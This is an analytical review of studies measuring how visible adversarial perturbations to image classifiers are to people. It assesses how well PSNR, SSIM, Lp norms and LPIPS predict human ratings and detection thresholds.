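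The case against L∞ is much stronger. Its typical error is more than a full grade on a five-grade scale. L∞ should work well for comparing different strengths of FGSM, since it equals the budget, but it can badly misrank images from different attacks. If FGSM changes every value in an image by 8 levels, and another attack changes one value by 40 and all the others by 1, L∞ is five times as large for the second image, though its change is almost certainly harder to see. L2 ranks the two images correctly. The weakness of L∞ is the study's most useful finding, because most attack papers state their budgets in L∞.

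The L0 result of 0.915 is puzzling because FGSM changes nearly every value in an image at any strength, so counting changed values should hardly distinguish a mild attack from a severe one. Fezza and colleagues do not explain it. In a later study of a wider range of attacks, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.182 for L0.

The other norms ranked as before in that study. L2 and PSNR tied again, at 0.885, ahead of MAD, the previous leader, at 0.868, SSIM at 0.827 and L∞ at 0.657. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), an experiment from the same year as Fezza's, found that neither pixel norms nor SSIM matched human judgments well. The closest measure it tested was a pixel norm, the 3-norm, which cubes the changes where L2 squares them.

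PSNR's lead over SSIM in the 2019 data is also less certain than it looks when the scores are given to three decimal places. If the 360 images were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.95 to 0.97 for PSNR and 0.92 to 0.95 for SSIM. But the images are 30 versions each of only 12 pictures, so the true intervals are probably wider, and a different set of 12 pictures might reverse the order.

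Fezza and colleagues also suggested using perceptual metrics instead of norms in attacks, but did not test this. An attack designed to keep SSIM high could produce patterns very different from those in the 360 images, so a correlation measured on these images may not hold for the new patterns.

### What the design favours

Several features of the study make high correlations easier to reach, most importantly the wide range of attack strengths. FGSM's largest budget is 200 times its smallest, a difference of 46 dB in PSNR before clipping or rounding. Even its two closest settings, 0.03 and 0.06, are 6 dB apart. Almost any measure of the perturbation's overall size can put such images in roughly the right order. Attack papers often rely on much smaller differences, such as the 0.4 dB between the X-shaped attack described earlier and its rival. A wide spread of ratings also raises the correlation,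 even if the typical error stays the same.

All the attacks also belong to one family and target one classifier. They mostly spread fine changes over the whole picture, so the study rarely tested the scores across different kinds of damage. With ordinary distortions, PSNR matches human judgments much better on one kind of noise than on many types together. The 2019 results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that alter a few pixels strongly, repaint a square block or use a generative network.

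The small number of pictures matters most for SSIM, which depends heavily on how much texture a photograph has. Twelve pictures can include both smooth skies and dense foliage, but they can't show how well the scores would perform across the variety of a normal test set.

Repetition may also have affected the observers. Each saw every picture thirty times, always next to its original, and could learn where speckle was easiest to see. They may have become better at spotting changes than an ordinary viewer. That would lower the ratings without necessarily changing their order, so it casts more doubt on claims about what people notice than on the rank correlations.

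### Converting the budgets to brightness levels

Readers can't tell how the observers rated the common budget of 8 levels out of 255, because Fezza and colleagues list their values of ε without stating the pixel scale. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of their attack software, defines ε relative to the model's input, whatever scale the input uses. Some programs store pixel values between 0 and 1, while Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, rescales them to between -1 and 1 for Inception v3, so that a given ε stands for half as many brightness levels.

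| FGSM budget ε | Levels, if inputs run from 0 to 1 | Levels, if inputs run from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.06 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.14 | 35.7 | 17.9 |
| 0.4 | 102 | 51 |

The setting nearest to 8 levels is therefore either the second weakest or the middle one. The uncertainty matters even more at 0.002, because an ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels. A change of 0.51 levels would round up to 1, but a change of 0.255 would round down to zero and leave the image unchanged.

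CleverHans's default settings are some evidence for the 0-to-1 scale. They clip the output of Deepfool and C&W to between 0 and 1. On inputs from -1 to 1, this would obviously alter the images by turning everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey. Many Deepfool images looked untouched, so the team must have either used inputs from 0 to 1 or changed the default.

The largest budgets are hard to interpret on either scale. BIM's largest ε is 3, more than the distance from black to white. By default, BIM takes ten steps of 0.05, so it can't change any pixel value by more than 0.5, and a budget of 3 has the same effect as one of 0.5. PGD by default starts from a random perturbation within the budget and then takes 40 steps of 0.01. At the largest PGD budget, 1.4, random noise could make up most of the change. The study does not report its step sizes, so it is unclear whether its strongest PGD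 images are mostly adversarial perturbation or mostly noise.

None of this affects the correlations, because the metrics compare the images themselves. But it makes the listed budgets unreliable for deriving a visibility threshold in brightness levels.

### The ratings since 2019

The images and a spreadsheet of the ratings are public on the project's page, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification (dataset)*, so anyone can measure the actual changes. But as of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a re-analysis, either with LPIPS or on the barely visible images alone.

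Later teams collected new ratings instead. In *Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images*, Mezher, Deng and Karam (2022) still saw "no clear consensus" on how well existing metrics work for attacks, and built another database to test them. Liu and colleagues cite the 2019 study but state that no public dataset of rated adversarial images was available. They also object that the 2019 rating scale gives the same top grade to all changes that people can hardly see.

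That objection matters most for the images rated between 4.5 and 5, the group most relevant to attack papers. A score can rank these images poorly and still have a correlation above 0.95 over all 360 images. If the spreadsheet gives each observer's grades, a re-analysis could count how many people gave each image a 5 and check whether PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS predicts that number.

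## Where people first notice a change, measured along ten kinds of perturbation

The 2019 ratings provide little information about how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Sen and colleagues measured that threshold by letting people adjust the strength with the arrow keys. The preprint *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* describes the same experiment. The team didn't test PSNR, but the two papers together contain enough numbers to work out what the results mean for it.

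The team used three photographs that often appear in attack papers: a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each had 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Eight of the ten perturbations were hand-made patterns. Two changed a single red value, in the central pixel or in a random one. Four changed 288 values: the red values of 288 scattered pixels, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, the red values around the animal's eyes, or all three colours in a central box of 8 × 12 pixels. One filled a central square of 101 × 101 pixels, and one covered the whole picture. Each pattern changed all its values by the same number of brightness levels, raising dark values and lowering bright ones to keep them within the valid range.

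The last two patterns came from FGSM and PGD attacks on the Inception v3 classifier. The team ran each attack once and let participants scale the result up or down. With FGSM, one key press changed each value by about a quarter of a level. Because the software rounded to whole levels, the picture changed only on about every fourth press.

The team recruited 68 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept data from 42. In each of four attention checks, the picture stayed clean until the twentieth press and then turned very noisy. The team excluded anyone who submitted before press 18 or after press 22 in any of these checks. With the hand-made patterns, participants could give up if they still saw no change at 128 levels. They gave up in about half of the trials with a single changed value, and those trials account for roughly three quarters of all give-ups.

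### A ratio that should be close to 1

A distance that matches human vision should have the same value at every pattern's threshold. To test this, the team took the median strength $a_v$ at which people noticed each pattern $v$, computed the distance $d$ between the original $x_0$ and the picture at that strength, and divided the largest result by the smallest:

$$\hat\kappa(d)=\frac{\max_{v}\, d(x_0+a_v v,\;x_0)}{\min_{v}\, d(x_0+a_v v,\;x_0)}.$$

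A perfect distance has a ratio of 1. Ten patterns can only underestimate the range over all possible patterns, because an untested one might fall outside it. With the give-ups left out, the ratios were:

| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |

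The network features are the 2,048 numbers in Inception v3's last hidden layer, compared here by Euclidean distance. Two other ways of comparing them gave 476 and 575 for the panda. Every ratio is well above 1, and 1 − SSIM looks by far the worst.

### Images that a budget of 8 misjudges

With the small box on the cat, the median participant first noticed the change at 35 levels, but Inception v3 began to classify the cat as a lynx at 20. An attacker could therefore use a strength between 20 and 34 with a fair chance of escaping notice, and a defender who considers only changes of up to 8 levels would not prepare for it. With FGSM on the panda, the median participant noticed the change at 4 levels, so people will probably notice an attack that uses the full 8.

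Sen and colleagues call the cat a type I error because the image exceeds the budget even though people can't tell it from the original. The panda is a type II error, a visible change that the budget allows. Lowering the budget to 4 would correct the panda error but rule out even more changes to the cat that people can't see, so no single L∞ limit avoids both errors.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already demonstrated type II errors with a cruder test. They showed 399 people tiny pictures of digits, animals or vehicles and asked what each showed. One group saw untouched pictures, another saw attacked ones, and a third saw pictures with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people too. On digits with under 5% of pixels changed on average, the three groups were right 95%, 97% and 3% of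 the time, respectively. On 32 × 32 colour photographs, the figures were 93%, 89% and 57% at an L2 of 6 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and 91%, 79% and 36% at an L∞ of 0.1.

The L2 experiment also tests PSNR, since an L2 of 6 on photographs of that size always gives a PSNR of 19.3 dB. At that PSNR, people correctly named 89% of the set that Sharif and colleagues had started from high-SSIM images, but only 57% of the set started from low-SSIM images, so SSIM evidently captured something that PSNR missed. But they also found that a portrait with another actor's face swapped in had an SSIM of 0.95, against 0.87 for the original portrait with added noise. Sen and colleagues point out that naming the content is also a lenient test, because people notice changes in a normal-sized picture well before they mistake what it shows.

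### Equally noticeable images, up to 19 dB apart

L2 converts directly into PSNR. On the macaw, the median L2 at the threshold was 1,049 (42.0 dB) for PGD and 4,402 (29.5 dB) for the whole-picture pattern. People found the two equally noticeable at these levels, although they are 12.5 dB apart. At 35 dB, the PGD pattern would be more than twice its threshold strength and the whole-picture pattern about half of its own, so a reader can't tell from a PSNR of 35 dB alone whether people would see the change.

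The panda shows a wider gap. These figures follow from the median thresholds in the preprint and, for FGSM, from the 4 levels that Sen and colleagues report:

| Pattern on the panda | Values changed | Threshold (levels) | L2 | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dots, all colours | 288 | 31 | 526 | 48.0 |
| Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 42.6 |
| 101 × 101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 42.0 |
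| FGSM | about 268,000 | 4 | 2,072 | 36.1 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 28.6 |

The first two rows rule out every pixel norm, and therefore PSNR, as a predictor of when people notice a change. Both patterns change 288 values by equal amounts, so any pixel norm predicts the same threshold for both, but people needed almost twice as large a change to notice it when it affected only red. In the cat image, the location of the change also mattered. The median threshold was 62 levels for scattered red dots and 37 for the same number of red values around the eyes.

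The square and the whole-picture pattern are even harder to reconcile with a norm. Under any norm that accounts for the size of the changes, changing every value by 9 levels is a larger change than changing a ninth of them by 6, but people noticed the square first. The team suspects that the square's edges stand out on a black-and-white animal.

Only two of the ten patterns came from real attacks, and the widest gaps involve the hand-made ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using PSNR to compare very different kinds of change, such as a small patch and a faint pattern over the whole picture, but weaker evidence against using it to compare two gradient attacks that both spread fine noise everywhere.

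The thresholds are probably lower than they would be for someone who sees only the perturbed image, because switching between it and the original can reveal faint changes as flicker.

### How much of the ratio comes from the units

The panda's ratio of 27,913 for 1 − SSIM makes SSIM look worse than it is. This distance is largely a squared error, as Otero, La Torre and colleagues (2020) also show in *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging*, so its square root is fairer to compare with L2. Taking the square root lowers the panda's ratio to 167, close to the 142.6 for L2. SSIM is also only slightly worse than L2 on the cat (109 against 89.7), but it remains clearly worse on the macaw (239 against 95.7).

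The ratio can be arbitrary because it depends on the measurement scale. The PSNR of the panda's just noticeable images ranges from 28.6 dB to about 71.7 dB, a ratio of only 2.5. PSNR would therefore come first in the team's table, even though it carries exactly the same information as L2.

The single-value patterns also inflate the ratios. When only one value changes, L2 equals the number of levels it changes by, so the panda's ratio implies that the median person who reported seeing such a change did so at 34.5 levels, a slightly different red in one of 89,401 pixels. Some of these people may have submitted without seeing anything, but their number is unknown because the experiment had no trials in which the picture never changed.

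Leaving out participants who gave up lowers this threshold further. If half the participants gave up at 128 levels, the median over everyone would be about 128 or more, and the L2 ratio would be at most 38. Without the single-value patterns, the five rows above give a ratio of 9.4 for L2 and 3.3 for the 3-norm, though the eye and box patterns could raise both. L∞ stays at about 14 because its extremes seem to be FGSM and the scattered red dots. L∞ had the lowest ratio on the panda in the team's table, but here it does worst of the three norms, as it did in the 2019 ratings.

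The single-value patterns distort the SSIM ratio because the team computed SSIM in windows of 7 × 7 pixels, so changing one pixel affects only 49 of nearly 86,000 windows. The average over all windows hardly changes, and the smallest distance, which is the denominator of the ratio, is therefore close to zero. The team released its raw data, so anyone could recompute the SSIM ratio without these patterns.

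The mismatch would remain under any conversion that preserves the order of the scores, because two just noticeable images with different scores would still have different scores. The team's significance tests are better evidence than the ratios here, because they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which depends only on the order of the values. On the panda, the SSIM values at the threshold differed between FGSM and the whole-picture pattern (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹). Taking square roots would not change that result, and the comparison involves no single-value pattern. On the macaw, the L2 thresholds differed between PGD and the whole-picture pattern (p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), and that result also holds for PSNR.

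### What the thresholds imply for LPIPS

The network distance in this experiment is a poor stand-in for LPIPS because it uses only the last hidden layer of a classifier instead of several layers. FGSM and PGD also attacked that same classifier, so they disturbed its features far more than their visibility would suggest. On the macaw image, the median distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD.

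In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) found that the early layers of the VGG16 classifier were better models of human vision than the deep ones. For each layer, they computed the pattern that should be easiest to see and the one that should be hardest, then measured how strong each had to be before people could reliably pick out the altered photograph. A good model of vision produces a large gap between these two thresholds. The test doesn't depend on the units of the model's output.

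They also built a metric closer to LPIPS, a weighted squared difference over all of VGG16's convolutional layers, with 13 weights fitted to the quality ratings in TID2008. It reached a linear correlation of 0.84 with held-out ratings, but predicted thresholds slightly worse than VGG16's early layers did without any fitting. A simple model of early vision with 12 parameters had a similar correlation (0.82) but predicted thresholds much better. A metric can therefore match quality ratings well and still predict poorly which changes people can see.

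In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) later tested LPIPS itself against human thresholds, though not on adversarial perturbations. To compare scores with different units, they used the TID2013 ratings to convert each score to a common scale. They then found the point on that scale at which people begin to see a difference, and measured how far a photograph must be rotated for each score to reach it. People first noticed the rotation at about 3.6 degrees. On ImageNet photographs, SSIM and LPIPS reached the threshold at 0.15 degrees, and root-mean-square error, which ranks images as PSNR does, reached it at 0.19. All three scores therefore cross the threshold at rotations too small for people to see. This also matters for attacks, since Sharif and colleagues describe small rotations and shifts that fool classifiers.

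LPIPS did much better in tests of faint patterns on a textured background. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, added a small striped patch to three kinds of background, at several multiples of the contrast at which people can just see it. They then correlated each score with those multiples:

| Score | Plain background | Striped background | Noisy background |
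|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 |

SSIM does badly on plain backgrounds because it reacts too strongly to the finest stripes, which people see poorly. It also shows little masking, even though its formula discounts errors in busy patches. LPIPS captures masking well without training on such data, but on a plain background it is no better than PSNR. If the same holds for photographs, LPIPS should predict how visible speckle is better over foliage than over a clear sky, where people notice it most easily.

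## Same-or-different judgments and the case for LPIPS

The tests with striped patches contained no attacked images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack and found a correlation of 0.94 between the average LPIPS value and how often people noticed the change. This is the main evidence that LPIPS suits adversarial images.

The team attacked photographs from ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class, with seven attacks. Two limit the size of the change, one under the L∞ norm and the other under L2. A third alters the frequency components that a JPEG file stores. StAdv moves pixels by small distances, and ReColorAdv shifts the picture's colours. The last two, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), can change the image in any way that keeps LPIPS below a limit.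 The team ran each attack at three strengths, producing 21 groups of images.

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the original and the attacked version in random order and answered "same" or "different". Each image appeared for one second, with a blank gap of 250 milliseconds between them, as in Zhang's trials. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" only 4.1% of the time, so even a perceptibility rate of 10% suggests that some people saw the change. The blank gap hides the flicker that probably helped Sen's participants, so people may have missed some changes that they would have caught in Sen's experiment.

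The number of answers is uncertain. The paper reports 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs, or five per pair and about 670 per group. But it also mentions about 1,000 answers per group, which would make 21,000, the total in Laidlaw and colleagues' conference slides. Either number is enough to measure a group's average to within a few percentage points.

The 0.94 is for LPIPS computed with AlexNet. A normally trained ResNet-50, a newer classifier, did almost as well. Even untrained networks with random weights beat L2, so part of the advantage seems to come from how such networks combine neighbouring pixels. The paper plots SSIM's correlation but doesn't state the number.

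According to the slides, L2 reached 0.88. LPIPS leaves about 12% of the variation between groups unexplained, compared with 23% for L2. But with only 21 groups, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and 0.72 to 0.95 for L2 even if the groups were independent, and they are not quite independent because each attack contributes three. LPIPS probably does better than L2 on these attacks, but how much better is uncertain.

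### A larger lead in the first version

LPIPS had a much larger lead in the first version of the paper, from June 2020, which described a study with 14 kinds of attack. L2 had a correlation of 0.58 and SSIM 0.68, while LPIPS reached 0.81 to 0.85 with three normally trained networks. The final study left out seven of the 14 kinds, including artificial fog, artificial snow and elastic warping. Such changes can add a lot of pixel error without looking like noise, which may explain why L2 did so much worse when the study included them. If so, LPIPS helps most when comparing very different kinds of change, where PSNR is least reliable.

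*Hide and Seek* (2022), a later study of 23 attacks and 24 metrics, also found that metrics based on structure or network features did better than others in one of its experiments. But no metric matched what people noticed across all the attacks.

The first version also lists results for each attack and strength. These are the seven attacks that the final study kept:

| Attack | Limits | Correct, weak | Correct, medium | Correct, strong |
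|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2, 4, 8 levels | 57% | 63% | 82% |
| L2 | 600, 1,200, 2,400 | 54% | 62% | 82% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 55% | 68% | 87% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 56% | 67% | 79% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 61% | 76% | 89% |
| PPGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 53% | 59% | 75% |
| LPA | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 63% | 71% | 77% |

The percentages are shares of correct answers, and the 0.94 was not calculated from them. None is below 53%, which suggests that participants in the first study could answer correctly half the time by guessing. If so, 82% correct would mean that about 64% of participants saw the change and half of the rest guessed right.

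On that reading, people noticed an L∞ attack in about two thirds of trials at the common budget of 8 levels, about a quarter at 4 levels and about a seventh at 2. These figures are consistent with Sen's threshold of 4 levels for FGSM on the panda, and they are evidence against the assumption that a budget of 8 makes an attack invisible.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test PSNR, but the table allows a rough check of whether it matches people's judgments. At 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for such classifiers, the three L2 limits correspond to PSNRs of 44.3, 38.3 and 32.3 dB. The L∞ limits guarantee at least 42.1, 36.1 and 30.1 dB. At each strength, people gave nearly the same share of correct answers for the two attacks, whose PSNRs probably differed by only about 2 dB. PSNR therefore seems adequate for comparing these two attacks, which both spread fine changes over the picture.

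PSNR would not necessarily have matched L2's linear correlation of 0.88. When the L2 limit rose by 600 and then by 1,200, correct answers rose by 8 and then by 20 points, which is close to a straight line. Both steps are 6 dB in PSNR, so the relationship with PSNR is curved. Fezza and colleagues allowed for such a relationship by fitting a curve first, but Laidlaw and colleagues describe no such fit.

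### An LPIPS without learned weights

The LPIPS in this study differs from the one that Zhang and colleagues fitted to human choices. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the learned weights, to avoid needing a dataset of human judgments, and took a square root at the end:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sqrt{\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right\|_2^2}.$$

Every channel therefore counts equally. AlexNet did almost as well on BAPPS without the weights, so the 0.94 is reasonable, though indirect, evidence for the weighted version too.

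The square root doesn't change how a score ranks individual pairs, but it does change the numbers. A distance of 0.25 in this study would be 0.0625 without the root. The largest possible value is also different. AlexNet's activations are never negative at the five layers used here, so the squared difference at any position is at most 2, and the distance can't exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Most papers use the weighted version without the root, so a reader can't use the table above to look up how visible a perturbation is when an attack paper reports an LPIPS of 0.24.

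LPIPS distances also depend on the network used to compute them. Laidlaw and colleagues note that AlexNet tends to give about twice the distance that ResNet-50 gives. In the first version of the study, they also tried networks that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images to make a classifier harder to fool. LPIPS computed with these networks had correlations of only 0.61 to 0.70, little better than L2's 0.58, so a network that resists attacks is not automatically a better model of what people see.

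### Twenty-one averages

Laidlaw and colleagues got the 0.94 by averaging LPIPS over all the images in a group and comparing this average with the group's perceptibility rate. The result shows that average LPIPS tends to be higher for attack settings that people notice more often. It doesn't show that LPIPS can rank the roughly 130 images within a group, because averaging removes the differences between them.

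As in the 2019 study, the range of strengths also makes a high correlation easier to reach. The team chose the limits so that people would notice different attacks about equally often at each strength. Computing the correlation separately within the seven weak groups, the seven medium groups and the seven strong groups would be a harder test.

Anyone can run such tests because the project's code repository, *perceptual-advex*, offers the study data for download. An analysis of single images would have to allow for noise in the answers. With five answers per pair, the perceptibility rate of one image can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. If half of all people would notice a change, the rate from five of them would typically miss the true value by 22 percentage points. Even a perfect metric would then correlate imperfectly with the measured rates. A better analysis would predict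 each answer separately from the image's LPIPS, then check whether LPIPS still improves the predictions once the model includes the attack and its strength.

### When the attack itself limits LPIPS

PPGD and LPA are the hardest cases for LPIPS, because they search for images that fool the classifier while keeping the LPIPS distance low. If LPIPS underrates some kind of visible change, these attacks could exploit it.

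PPGD works like PGD but measures each step in LPIPS. At every step, it estimates which small change would raise the classifier's error most for a given LPIPS distance. If the result exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$, the program shrinks the whole change until the image is back within it. LPA instead subtracts a penalty from the error $\mathcal{L}$ that it tries to raise:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

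Here $\tilde x$ is the attacked image, $x$ the original, $y$ the correct label and $f$ the classifier. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with LPIPS outside it. The program starts with $\lambda=0.01$ and multiplies it by ten whenever the search ends outside the limit, up to a value of 100. If the image is still outside the limit, the program shrinks the change the same way PPGD does.

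At the same LPIPS limit, people were right more often about LPA than about PPGD. The gap in the first version's table was 10 percentage points at a limit of 0.25, 12 at 0.5 and 2 at 1. If these groups had about 670 answers each, as in the final study, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. PPGD's images may have stayed further below the limit and so had lower LPIPS than LPA's. If not, LPIPS failed to capture a difference that people could see. LPA also fooled a specially trained classifier far more often, 85% of the time at the middle limit against 24.5% for PPGD.

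It is less clear whether people notice these two attacks more often than other attacks with the same LPIPS. The final paper shows each group's average LPIPS only as a point in a chart. The overall correlation of 0.94 allows for some bias, because the typical error is still about a third of the spread between groups. If the perceptibility rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, that error would be 8 or 9 points, so people could notice one attack somewhat more often than its LPIPS predicts without lowering the correlation much. Only six of the 21 groups come from attacks that limit LPIPS, so the correlation mostly reflects attacks that don't.

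### Which classifier the attack targets

Laidlaw and colleagues ran each attack against a classifier they had trained to resist it. Attacks on such classifiers tend to produce coarser changes that follow the shapes in the picture, while attacks on ordinary classifiers tend to produce changes closer to speckle. The study therefore provides less evidence about speckle, even though many attack papers target ordinary classifiers.

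Computing LPIPS with the network under attack is also risky. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, used PGD to attack a VGG-16 classifier with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels. For comparison, Bezirganyan added perturbations made for some photographs to other photographs. These reused perturbations were about as large as the real attacks, but they misled the classifier only 7.2% of the time, compared with 99% for the real attacks.

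A good measure of visibility should give similar values to both sets, apart from differences in how well a pattern blends into a picture. LPIPS with VGG-16 gave clearly higher values to the real attacks. Bezirganyan measured the gap as the average distance the values in one set would have to move to match the other set. The gap was 0.181 with VGG-16 but only 0.005 with AlexNet. So for this attack, LPIPS with VGG-16 partly measured how badly the attack had disturbed VGG-16, and switching to AlexNet removed nearly all of the problem.

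Bezirganyan nevertheless concluded that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing PGD with Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much brightness moves between pixels and how far. The experiment shows that LPIPS can react to something other than visibility, but because it had no human raters, it doesn't show how often this would change a comparison. It is still a good reason for researchers who test attacks to compute LPIPS with a network they did not attack.

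### From a correlation to a limit on attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues used their result to justify a new threat model, meaning the set of changes that a defence assumes an attacker may make. Their model allows any change with an LPIPS distance of at most $\varepsilon$, instead of limiting a pixel norm. They trained classifiers on attacks within this limit, a method they call perceptual adversarial training, and tested them on ImageNet-100 against five attacks that had no LPIPS limit. The best of these classifiers resisted all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained on just one of the five. This shows that the limit covers a useful range of attacks, but not that people would miss every change within it. At a limit of 1, participants in the first study judged 75% to 77% of the pairs correctly. Some later defences kept the LPIPS limit, while other researchers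 questioned it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) accepts that learned scores match human judgment better than pixel norms do, but shows that attackers can reverse a score's result without changing people's judgment. Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced LPIPS in the two LPIPS-based attacks with R-LPIPS, their version trained to resist such manipulation. A classifier with perceptual adversarial training withstood the original attacks fairly well but was highly vulnerable to the new ones. This may be because the same numerical limit allows larger changes under R-LPIPS, so the result alone doesn't show which score is closer to human judgment.

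## 10,586 attacked images rated for visibility

Liu and colleagues' Adversarial Perturbation Stealthiness Assessment Dataset (APSD) contains 10,586 attacked versions of 400 photographs, and 15 people rated each version. These ratings can show how well a score ranks individual images, which the 21 group averages behind the 0.94 for LPIPS cannot.

The photographs come from ImageNet and two other public collections. They cover more than 200 categories, range from plain skies to grass and fur, and measure 512 × 512 pixels after resizing. Fezza and colleagues had only twelve pictures and six gradient attacks. APSD has twelve attacks of five kinds, in 36 settings:

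| Kind of attack | Attacks | Settings | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | FGSM, MIM, PGD, NES | 20 | Fine pattern over the whole picture |
| Optimisation | C&W | 1 | Very faint pattern |
| Generative network | CDP, AdvGAN, GAP, GUAP | 8 | Visible artefacts |
| Pixel | SimBA, Pixle | 4 | Strong changes to few pixels |
| Block | Square | 3 | Altered square regions |

All the attacks target one classifier, Inception v3, and the dataset includes only images that fooled it. If the team ran every setting on all 400 photographs, about a quarter of the attempts failed. Weak attacks fail more often, so the dataset probably has fewer faint perturbations than you would expect from the list of settings.

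Liu and colleagues call APSD the first large-scale dataset of its kind, but *Adversarial Example Quality Assessment* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented another at about the same time. Mezher and colleagues built a rating database in 2022.

### Grading changes that nobody noticed

To rank the changes that all get the top grade on the usual five-grade scale, Liu and colleagues split the rating into two steps.

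Observers first saw the original on the left and the attacked image on the right, and had five seconds to decide whether they could see a difference. Those who saw one graded how annoying it was, and the rest opened a difference map, a grey picture of the change alone. The map weights the differences in red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, because the eye is most sensitive to green, then adds them and multiplies the sum by 5. Observers then raised the multiplier, to at most 20, until the change appeared.

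| Observer's judgment | Score |
|---|---|
| Visible and very annoying | 0 to 19 |
| Visible and annoying | 20 to 39 |
| Visible and slightly annoying | 40 to 59 |
| Visible but not annoying | 60 to 79 |
| Not noticed, appears in the map at 5× | 80 |
| Not noticed, appears at 10× | 85 |
| Not noticed, appears at 15× | 90 |
| Not noticed, appears at 20× | 95 |
| Not noticed, does not appear even at 20× | 100 |

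The team divided the scores by 100, so a mean opinion score in APSD runs from 0 to 1. They treat an average of 0.8 or more as "hardly perceptible", but an image can reach that average even if many observers saw the change. If eight observers miss it and give 90, while seven see it and give 75, the average is 0.83, although nearly half of them noticed.

The observers also had unusual practice, so they probably noticed more than a casual viewer would. Sixty people, aged 22 to 30, worked in four groups of 15, and each group rated all the attacked versions of 100 photographs. Each person therefore rated about 2,650 pairs, with about 26 versions of every photograph. About three fifths of the observers already knew something about adversarial attacks. Each time they opened a difference map, observers saw exactly where an attack had changed the image, which could help them spot a similar pattern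 later. They viewed the images from an ordinary distance of four times the image height, at which one degree of the visual field covers about 36 pixels, almost the same as in the 2019 study.

### PSNR ahead of SSIM

PSNR matched the ratings better than SSIM did, the reverse of the order on LIVE:

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GMSD | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| PSNR | 0.885 | 0.879 |
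| L2 | 0.885 | 0.741 |
| MAD | 0.868 | 0.818 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.853 | 0.698 |
| SSIM | 0.827 | 0.748 |
| L1 | 0.796 | 0.730 |
| L∞ | 0.657 | 0.292 |
| L0 | 0.182 | 0.137 |

GMSD (gradient magnitude similarity deviation) compares edge strength at each point and measures how unevenly the damage spreads across the image. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

The rank correlations are a better guide than the linear ones. Liu and colleagues rescaled every score to between 0 and 1, which doesn't change a linear correlation, and they describe no curve fitting. As in the 2019 study, the gap between PSNR (0.879) and L2 (0.741) comes entirely from PSNR's logarithm. PSNR's large lead over GMSD and MS-SSIM in the second column may also come partly from units.

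If scores and ratings were jointly normal, these rank correlations would mean that PSNR puts about 15% of all image pairs in the wrong order, SSIM about 18% and L∞ about 26%. Most of the misordered pairs would have similar ratings.

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a clear example of PSNR misranking two attacked versions of the same picture. The version attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels, has a PSNR of 28.35 dB and an average rating of 0.33, which is in the "annoying" range. The version attacked with GUAP, which here shifts pixels slightly instead of adding noise, has a lower PSNR of 27.36 dB but a higher rating of 0.58. PSNR counts a slightly displaced edge as a large error, but people mind it less than speckle. The pair is good evidence against using PSNR to compare attacks of different kinds. It is weaker evidence about stealth, since observers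 saw both changes and found even the better one slightly annoying.

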